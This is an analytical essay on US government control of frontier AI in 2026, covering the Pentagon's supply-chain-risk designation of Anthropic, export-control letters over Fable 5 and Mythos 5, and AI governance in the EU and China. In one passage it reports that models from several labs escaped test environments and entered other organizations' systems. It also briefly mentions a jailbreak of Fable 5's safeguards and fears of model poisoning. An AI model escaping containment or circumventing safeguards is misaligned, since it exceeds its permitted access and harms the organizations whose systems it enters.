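Anthropic let the American military use its model Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, and then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

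### From negotiation to blacklist

The two limits existed only in the contract. Judge Rita Lin explained in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon had not previously treated the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the July 2025 contract with both limits in place.

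That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, and officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

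The distrust then grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

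On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

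Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater".

The Pentagon nevertheless kept negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day and sued in two courts on March 9.

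### Whether the Defense Production Act could have worked

Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply. A company that willfully refuses to prioritize a government order as the act requires commits a crime.

Commerce Department regulations allow a company to turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if it does not supply what was ordered. The company cannot give the government worse terms than comparable customers, but Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its terms for the public. Anthropic could therefore have argued that the two limits were part of its regular terms. The government could have replied that the exception for regular terms covers matters such as price and payment, and that Congress never meant it to give suppliers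 a say in military operations.

New contract terms would not have helped the Pentagon if Claude itself refused a task. The Pentagon would then have needed a retrained model, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply such models.

The threat also weakened the government's later case. Lin pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, only days before Hegseth called the company a danger.

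### One designation, two laws

The government more often applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws that define the term differently.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
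|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

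The 2010 law authorizes a much narrower ban than Hegseth announced. It lets the Pentagon stop a company from supplying products for national-security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. It does not cover other agencies or a defense contractor's unrelated business. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. But law firms had already warned military contractors to reconsider their dealings with the company, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

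Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She read the 2010 law as a defense against covert sabotage and thought it had little to do with an open disagreement over a contract. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military installed it, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version before using it.

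Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result. She concluded that officials were violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public.

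The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war.

In the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a company could be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law without a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he took "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude behaves, so it could withhold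 a function the Pentagon wanted. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favored AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that words such as "sabotage" in the same definition showed that Congress meant deceptive acts, and that an honest company enforcing its published terms did not fit. Her reading seems more natural, since almost any software company controls how its product works. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors.

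On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their military work.

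### A supplier's veto

The government mainly argues that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, says that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. Michael also raised a practical worry, saying Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, but a commander could reasonably object even to having to make that call.

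This is a good reason to buy from another company. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could do this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government said ending its own contracts would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. But Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could address it.

In June 2026 Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, with a clause requiring that no vendor be able to disable or alter systems the military depends on. A general rule like this is a better answer to the operational risk than a blacklist, because it applies to every supplier and doesn't require officials to judge a company's attitude. The clause's effect depends on what counts as altering a system. Anthropic might satisfy a narrow version, since it cannot reach Claude once the military has installed it.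 Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, however, a developer also changes a system by training its next version. An AI company could not meet a rule that broad without giving up some control over training.

The clause also leaves the original disagreement unresolved. Anthropic's limits were contractual promises, which a company can insist on even if it has no technical power to disable a system.

### Punishment or a step toward control

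Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, said the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for a contract disagreement. Ball joined a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former military leaders also backed Anthropic, as did some employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities.

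The government's conduct supports Ball's view. In April senior White House officials talked to Amodei about working together on Mythos. If the administration had really feared sabotage, it probably would not have held those talks or let the NSA use the model.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief for Anthropic, saw the dispute as a possible first step toward partial nationalization. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits that description better than the designation does. Using the Act would have given officials control over how Anthropic supplied its main product while leaving the company in private hands. The designation instead pushed Anthropic out of military work.

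The designation could still give the government more control over the rest of the industry. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. This would be a form of soft nationalization, though the government's leverage over each company would depend on how much that company needed military customers.

### Which earlier law would have mattered

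A civilian law on frontier model safety probably would not have prevented the dispute, because rules on testing models or reporting accidents do not normally determine what the military may ask for in a contract. A civilian testing body could have given an independent opinion on whether Claude had a backdoor or was reliable enough for weapons. That would have been useful because the only official risk assessment came from the Pentagon's negotiator, but Hegseth could still have insisted on his terms.

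Limits on the military itself would have helped more. Anthropic was trying to secure by contract two restrictions that it thought the law did not provide. If Congress had already banned both uses, Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" without giving up much. The restrictions would also have come from elected legislators, which would have answered the government's complaint about a private veto.

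Legislators had proposed parts of such a law. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed in April 2024, would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It did not become law, and it would have restricted only one source of material for mass surveillance. A 2023 bill would have kept AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control, a much narrower limit than Anthropic's. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress.

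Congress could also have defined supply chain risk more carefully in 2018. The two lawsuits are close to a natural experiment because they concern the same company, the same dispute and nearly the same evidence. Different judges decided them, which could explain some of the difference in outcome. But Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so Anthropic might have won both cases if Congress had reused the 2010 wording.

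This supports the softening claim, but only for laws that limit what security officials can do. It also shows how officials can put an existing statute to a new use, since the Pentagon used a law against supply chain threats to exclude an American company over its contract terms. A broadly worded AI safety law could be used similarly. The narrower supply chain law did not stop Hegseth from announcing a ban he had no authority to impose, but it helped Anthropic get a court order against the ban 17 days after it sued.

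## Government control of frontier model releases, April to October 2026

While Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over two contract terms, other parts of the government were deciding who could use the company's newest models. No federal statute set out how to make these decisions. In June 2026 the Trump administration said it had no power to license AI models, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to take two models offline. By the end of September it was asking the companies to regulate themselves.

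| Date | What happened | Who led | Force over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Agreements on early access to models | CAISI | Only what each company accepted |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | None on paper |
| June 12 | Export control letter to Anthropic | Commerce Department | Binding until June 30 |
| June 26 | Limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | "The U.S. government", in OpenAI's words | A request |
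| Early August | Testing framework finished but not published | The agencies named in the June order | Voluntary on paper |
| September 29 | Executive Order 14434, on the term "super intelligence" | The president's science adviser | None |
| September 29 | White House accord | The president and six companies | A promise |

### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The government first responded through CAISI, its civilian testing center. On May 5, according to the consultancy EY, the administration announced that CAISI had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release.

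The White House was also drafting an executive order. One early version asked for 90 days of access to models before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but canceled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to risk that lead (Fortune, 2026).

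It is unclear how much Trump's objection changed the order. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order Trump signed on June 2 as nearly identical to it. Either Trump had refused a text much like the one he later signed, or his staff had rewritten it within a day. The cut from 90 days to 30 probably came before the leak.

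Most of the order's text is about cyber defense. For example, the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. The part about frontier models gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security) 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers.

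Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government 30 days of early access to it. The developer and the government would then choose together which "trusted partners" got the model next. This gives officials some say over which companies get a valuable product before their competitors, though it has received less attention than the government's own early access.

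The order does not mention the testing center that had signed the May agreements. The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on the test and the framework. But the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models are covered, and the officials the director has to consult include no one from Commerce or NIST. Because the test measures only hacking, the order as worded would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because it helped people make biological weapons.

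Critics at the time usually complained that the order did too little. Axios made this criticism in the headline of *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The lawyer Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead", because the framework was not binding.

### The letter that took two models offline

On June 10, Amodei published an essay calling for compulsory testing of frontier models. Two days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

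The concern was that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that limited its use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other models on the market posed the same risks, and that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

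Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter rather than a general rule. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and cited two authorities. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies. The other was a regulation written mainly to keep American goods and technology away from foreign military-intelligence agencies.

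Fortune noted that the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check its customers' citizenship. Its older models stayed available.

Nationality was an odd basis for the restriction. If a jailbreak let people use Fable 5 to attack computers, an American criminal could use it just as easily as a foreign one. The letter reduced that danger only because Anthropic could not comply with it as narrowly as it was written. The government probably used nationality because the fastest power available was export law, which is about foreigners.

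The letter also cut off friendly governments' access to Mythos, which many of them were using to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, found this "baffling" from an administration that was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. A week earlier, in NSPM-11, Trump had insisted that no vendor should be able to cut off an AI system that Americans depended on for national security.

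The requirement lasted 18 days. Lutnick withdrew it on June 30 in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and Altman began a post about the change with "Bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

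The request and the approval had no evident legal basis, but they did not need one because OpenAI agreed. The episode went further than the June order, which provided for up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners got a model, but not for the government to then decide when the public could have it.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

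The secrecy is harder to defend for the framework than for the test. Test questions lose their value once models can learn them, and publishing the threshold might reveal to adversaries some of what the NSA considers dangerous. But the framework could leave out the questions and the threshold and still describe who submits a model, how long the government may keep it and who gets it next. Other companies, customers and allied governments need to know those rules to plan.

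### The September order and accord

By September there was better evidence that frontier models could be dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments, in several cases entering other organizations' systems. The two documents Trump signed on September 29 sounded momentous but required very little, although many people had expected stronger federal rules.

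Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order does not state that machines have surpassed people. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the new term for now covers exactly the systems that federal law already defines as AI. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording.

The order could still matter later because it gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, notes that several statutes use the current definition, including those that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. A new definition could therefore widen or narrow what those laws cover. The firm expects Kratsios's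 proposal to follow his speech to the UN Security Council on September 23, in which he argued against new international bodies to govern AI.

The second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is about a page long, plus signatures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

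1. Staff monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

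This is a sensible design, roughly how banks organize their risk management. If these layers had worked as described, they might have caught some of the summer's incidents. But the accord sends the auditor's findings to the company's own board and puts no government agency in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

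The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also said it was a start. The text allows for this view by stating that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

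Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. So the administration's public policy in the autumn was to let the companies regulate themselves and have police and intelligence agencies deal with everyone else, though the unpublished framework still existed.

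### How a voluntary scheme came to bind

Executive Order 14409 says its section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls the government's later actions a stark contradiction of that clause.

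Politically they were, but legally they were not. The clause limits only what officials may read into that one section of the order, and another clause preserves any authority that a law gives to a department. Congress had already given Commerce its export powers, so Trump's promise about licensing never applied to them. A company that read the order as protection from compulsory controls misread it, as most people without a lawyer would have.

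The letter to Anthropic made later government requests harder to refuse. When officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch two weeks later, the company knew what had just happened to its competitor. Conner, whose think tank leans left, concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI never said it felt threatened, and it had other reasons to cooperate, including its Pentagon contract. But Altman's post shows that the company would have preferred the open launch, and the letter is the most obvious reason it didn't insist.

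A company that wanted to resist would have had trouble finding grounds to do so. It could not show that its model fell below the threshold, because the threshold was secret. The order gave it no rights enforceable in court, and Congress had shielded most export decisions from ordinary review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made the directive public, so outside lawyers at first had to work from Anthropic's description of it.

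On June 18 a bipartisan group in the House asked Lutnick to explain the legal and technical basis for the letter, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls*. Several senators later asked the administration for information about the framework. These requests are a weak form of legislative scrutiny because officials can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena.

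### Licensing without a license

Conner's phrase for the result, "de facto licensing", captures the important fact that by July a leading company was waiting for the government's approval before releasing a product. The evidence is a little thin, since it comes mostly from one recall and one delayed launch in the same month. Conner also warns that the White House could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but they are hard to dismiss because the public would have no reliable way to find out if something like this happened.

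The term "licensing" is in one respect too generous for the June 2026 arrangement, because OpenAI had neither the published criteria nor the right of appeal that usually come with a license. The arrangement had some of the compulsion of licensing and was even less open than a testing agreement.

Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call", as Pompilio mentions. The title fits the following weeks even better, because a chief executive's complaint to the White House preceded the recall and OpenAI's launch date depended on private conversations. On this reading, the lack of rules is a bigger problem than the government's power over releases itself, because companies with good connections can use that power while others have to guess.

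RUSI's interpretation that governments are treating frontier AI as a security issue fits the NSA's role in Executive Order 14409 well, but it fits the events of June less well because Commerce issued the letter and the agency that asked OpenAI to wait has not been publicly identified.

### Whether the danger justified it

The best case for the government is that it faced a new danger with poor tools. A company with the expertise to judge had warned officials that people could get around the safeguards on a very widely used model. Each day of delay would give attackers more time if the warning was right, while acting on a mistaken warning would cost Anthropic some revenue before it got its models back, as it did within three weeks. Conner, one of the arrangement's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have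 done the same.

This is a good argument for the government being able to act quickly, but a weaker defense of how it acted. Anthropic said that other models already on the market posed the same risks. If that was true, officials had either singled out one company or overlooked the others. Otherwise, they could have published evidence to disprove the claim, at least after Anthropic had taken the models down and the urgency had passed. Anthropic was also suing the administration at the time. There is no proof that the lawsuit influenced the letter, but written criteria would have made that suspicion easier to dispel.

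Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, wrote that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had caused the government's reaction and that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, though he objected to the letter as an escalation in centralizing control over computing.

LeCun's charge is weaker than the timing suggests. Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models, and two days later the government blocked his. But he had asked for testing by a qualified third party first. After the letter, Anthropic repeated that such a power should belong to a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government was reportedly responding to a particular jailbreak rather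 than to Amodei's request. It also held back GPT-5.6, whose maker was trying to launch it without restrictions. Anthropic's warnings probably made officials more nervous, but a model with these abilities would have made them nervous anyway.

### What the gap in the law explains

These months are good evidence for the premise that governments will intervene in AI once they see it as strategically decisive. Trump had repealed Biden's AI order, opposed new federal rules, and refused in May to sign anything that might slow American companies down. His administration still took control of two releases in June, within about two months of Mythos. A government more willing to regulate would probably have intervened too.

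They also fit the prediction that the executive acts when legislators have not. The alarm had not led Congress to pass any legislation by the end of September, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI policy. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed major laws within weeks. In 2026 there was no comparable disaster, and alarm alone seems to have moved the executive but not Congress.

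Trump's repeal of compulsory reporting in January 2025 had widened the gap, as Just Security points out. If companies had still been required to report their red-teaming results, Commerce might have had its own records on Fable 5's safeguards instead of depending on Amazon. The reports would not necessarily have changed the decision, though, because a company's own tests could easily miss a jailbreak that another company finds.

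The case only partly fits Leicht's ratchet. The government took sweeping action and then retreated, but it kept a framework, as Leicht predicts. However, the September accord moved away from a security takeover, and without the framework's text, nobody can tell how much control the government kept.

The prediction that *security agencies* would take over also needs qualifying. The NSA got considerable power to decide which models count, but the most coercive act came from Commerce, a civilian department, using a security law. The sociologist Alondra Nelson described the administration's approach earlier in the year as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", with trade restrictions and industrial policy used in place of ordinary regulation. Commerce's civilian status gave Anthropic very little protection, because the statute it used lacked most of the safeguards that make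 civilian oversight valuable.

CAISI played a smaller part. Its agreements in May helped make early government access seem normal, and the June order put a similar arrangement under officials led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. This mildly supports the ready-made tool objection. However, there is no public evidence that the June 12 letter relied on CAISI's tests or staff, and Commerce could have sent it without CAISI. Commerce used export law, which Congress had written for other purposes, rather than anything AI safety advocates had built.

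### Whether a statute would have bound the same officials

Commerce was already acting under a statute on June 12, so a new statute would not automatically have stopped it. If Congress had passed an AI safety law in 2025 with a careful procedure for blocking models, Lutnick could still have chosen the export law because it was faster and harder to challenge. To prevent this, Congress would have had to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model's release, or open export decisions about AI models to court review.

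A law without such a clause might still have influenced what officials did. If the review agency that Rasser proposes had existed and could have quickly checked the jailbreak and ordered a fix, a worldwide shutdown would have been much harder to justify within the government and to Congress. This assumes officials wanted to solve the problem with as little disruption as possible. Any who wanted to hurt Anthropic would have looked for the most disruptive power available.

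Courts would have had trouble acting in time even under a better law. The Anthropic customer who challenged the letter in court did so on its eleventh day, and Commerce withdrew the letter a week later. In the supply chain dispute, Anthropic got its first court order 17 days after suing, which was quick by normal standards. An agency can therefore impose a short shutdown and lift it before a judge rules on its legality. A useful statute would need to make the restriction expire unless officials justified it within days, rather than leave the company to sue.

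The June letter rested on a disputed reading of export law. A statute that clearly allowed the government to block models would remove that doubt, but it would also give the power to every later president. Whether such a statute would be an improvement depends on how narrowly Congress defined the danger. The two supply chain laws suggest that a few words in a definition can decide a case.

The GPT-5.6 launch would have been the hardest part to regulate, because officials only made a request, and no law can stop them from asking. But if OpenAI had had a legal right to launch on a fixed date unless the government gave written reasons against it, it could have refused with much less risk than it faced two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

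## Rivalry with China: the European Union, the United States and China compared

A careful statute might have limited what American officials did in June 2026, but it would not have stopped them from worrying about China. If the pressure to treat AI as a security matter comes from abroad, a domestic regulator may not be able to reduce it much.

### How rivalry could defeat regulation

Skeptics argue that the rivalry affects governments in much the same way whatever their domestic laws. Officials in each country cannot see how far the other's labs have got, so they assume the worst. A model that finds software flaws is useful to an army whether or not a civilian agency has approved it, so security agencies want to get it early and keep it from the rival. Officials start to see rules that slow companies down as helping the other side. Each government thinks it is defending itself, but the other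 sees a threat and responds in kind.

Politicians describe AI as a contest between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's advice that, to beat China, the United States should innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security. As early as 2018, Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders to seize the high ground in core AI technologies.

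Each side also assumes the worst about the other's actions. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will override a lab's safety limits once AI becomes important enough. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. Neither group pays much attention to the other country's AI regulations.

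### Whether deregulating helps a country win

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real. The claim that giving up safeguards helps anyone win it depends on three beliefs, all of which Abiri rejects: that a lead gained this way will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away.

There is fairly good evidence that leads are short. In January 2024, the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and, in 2024, almost twelve times as much private investment. But people who vote on chatbot answers may not notice the abilities that matter to an army. RUSI's analysis from June 2026 describes some freely downloadable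 models as close to the frontier on hacking tests, with closed models still ahead on the hardest work.

A lead of a few months can also be very valuable, as the NSA's reported use of Mythos against Chinese networks suggests. Abiri grants that a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. Such benefits would be more likely if AI systems took over AI research, because the leader could then pull further ahead. Abiri answers that early rules on chemical weapons did not stop defensive research. That is true, but it doesn't show that a lead in AI would fade.

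Most of Abiri's evidence on speed comes from other industries. The median review time for a new American drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, partly by charging companies fees. This shows that reform can make a regulator faster, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules slow companies down, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

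Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri cites the delay to show that China is not the lawless competitor American lobbyists describe. But if leads last only months, a six-month delay is a serious setback. Most leading Chinese models were later approved within weeks, once companies had standardized their paperwork. The worst delays may therefore come when a regulatory system is new, which slightly favors regulating early.

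Abiri is most persuasive on security. A country that races to build a powerful model and guards it badly may be building it for its rivals, who can steal it and remove its safeguards. Rules on protecting models could therefore help a country in the race. However, the spread of technology also limits what domestic rules can achieve, because an American testing law does nothing about a Chinese model that anyone can download. Abiri proposes international cooperation as the remedy, but also describes how rivalry has reduced cooperation to voluntary declarations.

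Abiri is mainly concerned with governments that remove rules. In 2026 American officials kept civilian rules weak but still took control of two releases, so fear of falling behind does not produce a free market in AI. This supports the skeptics only partly, because the United States had no strong civilian regulator that rivalry could have overwhelmed, and because fear of losing the lead also held the security agencies back when Trump refused to sign the order in May.

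### Three ways of governing AI

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | A statute, the AI Act of 2024 | Internet regulators' rules, from 2022 | Executive orders and older security laws |
| Who examines models | The AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration | The NSA, CAISI and other agencies, by voluntary arrangement |
| What companies know in advance | Published powers and grounds for using them | Published rules with broad political terms | Little, since the threshold is classified |
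| Military use | Outside the Act | Under party and state control | Mostly up to the president and the Pentagon |

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the AI Office the power to demand documents and test models. The office can test a model if the documents do not settle whether the company is complying or if the model may pose a systemic risk. It can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts. Under the timetable in the original Act, these powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little record of how the office uses them.

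The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. A company that sells the same system to hospitals still has to follow the Act for that use. The Act would therefore not stop a European government from starting a secret military project. This is close to the outcome Tabarrok feared, in which companies face tight rules and armies face few.

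China also regulated early, and it gave the main responsibility for AI to an internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, rather than to the army. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on generative AI in August 2023. Companies have to file their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, companies had registered 346 generative AI services.

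China's final 2023 rules were milder than the draft. According to Abiri, officials dropped a blanket requirement for advance licenses and an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept the political controls. Competition with the United States seems to have led them to drop some rules that would have slowed companies down, but not those that protect the party. Chinese companies and citizens also have little chance of challenging the regulator through independent courts or a free press. China's example therefore shows that early civilian regulation can serve state security, but it provides little evidence about what accountable regulation would do.

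According to The Cairo Review, Beijing has little need to seize its AI labs because it already steers them, and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the labs useful. Beijing would probably take harsher measures, according to the article, if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or labs moved too much of their computing abroad. A military crisis over Taiwan or an American breakthrough could also lead to harsher measures, and better domestic regulation would prevent neither. If early regulation makes a takeover less likely in China, the main reason is that the state already has most of the control a takeover would bring.

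On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Some controls already apply, because exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

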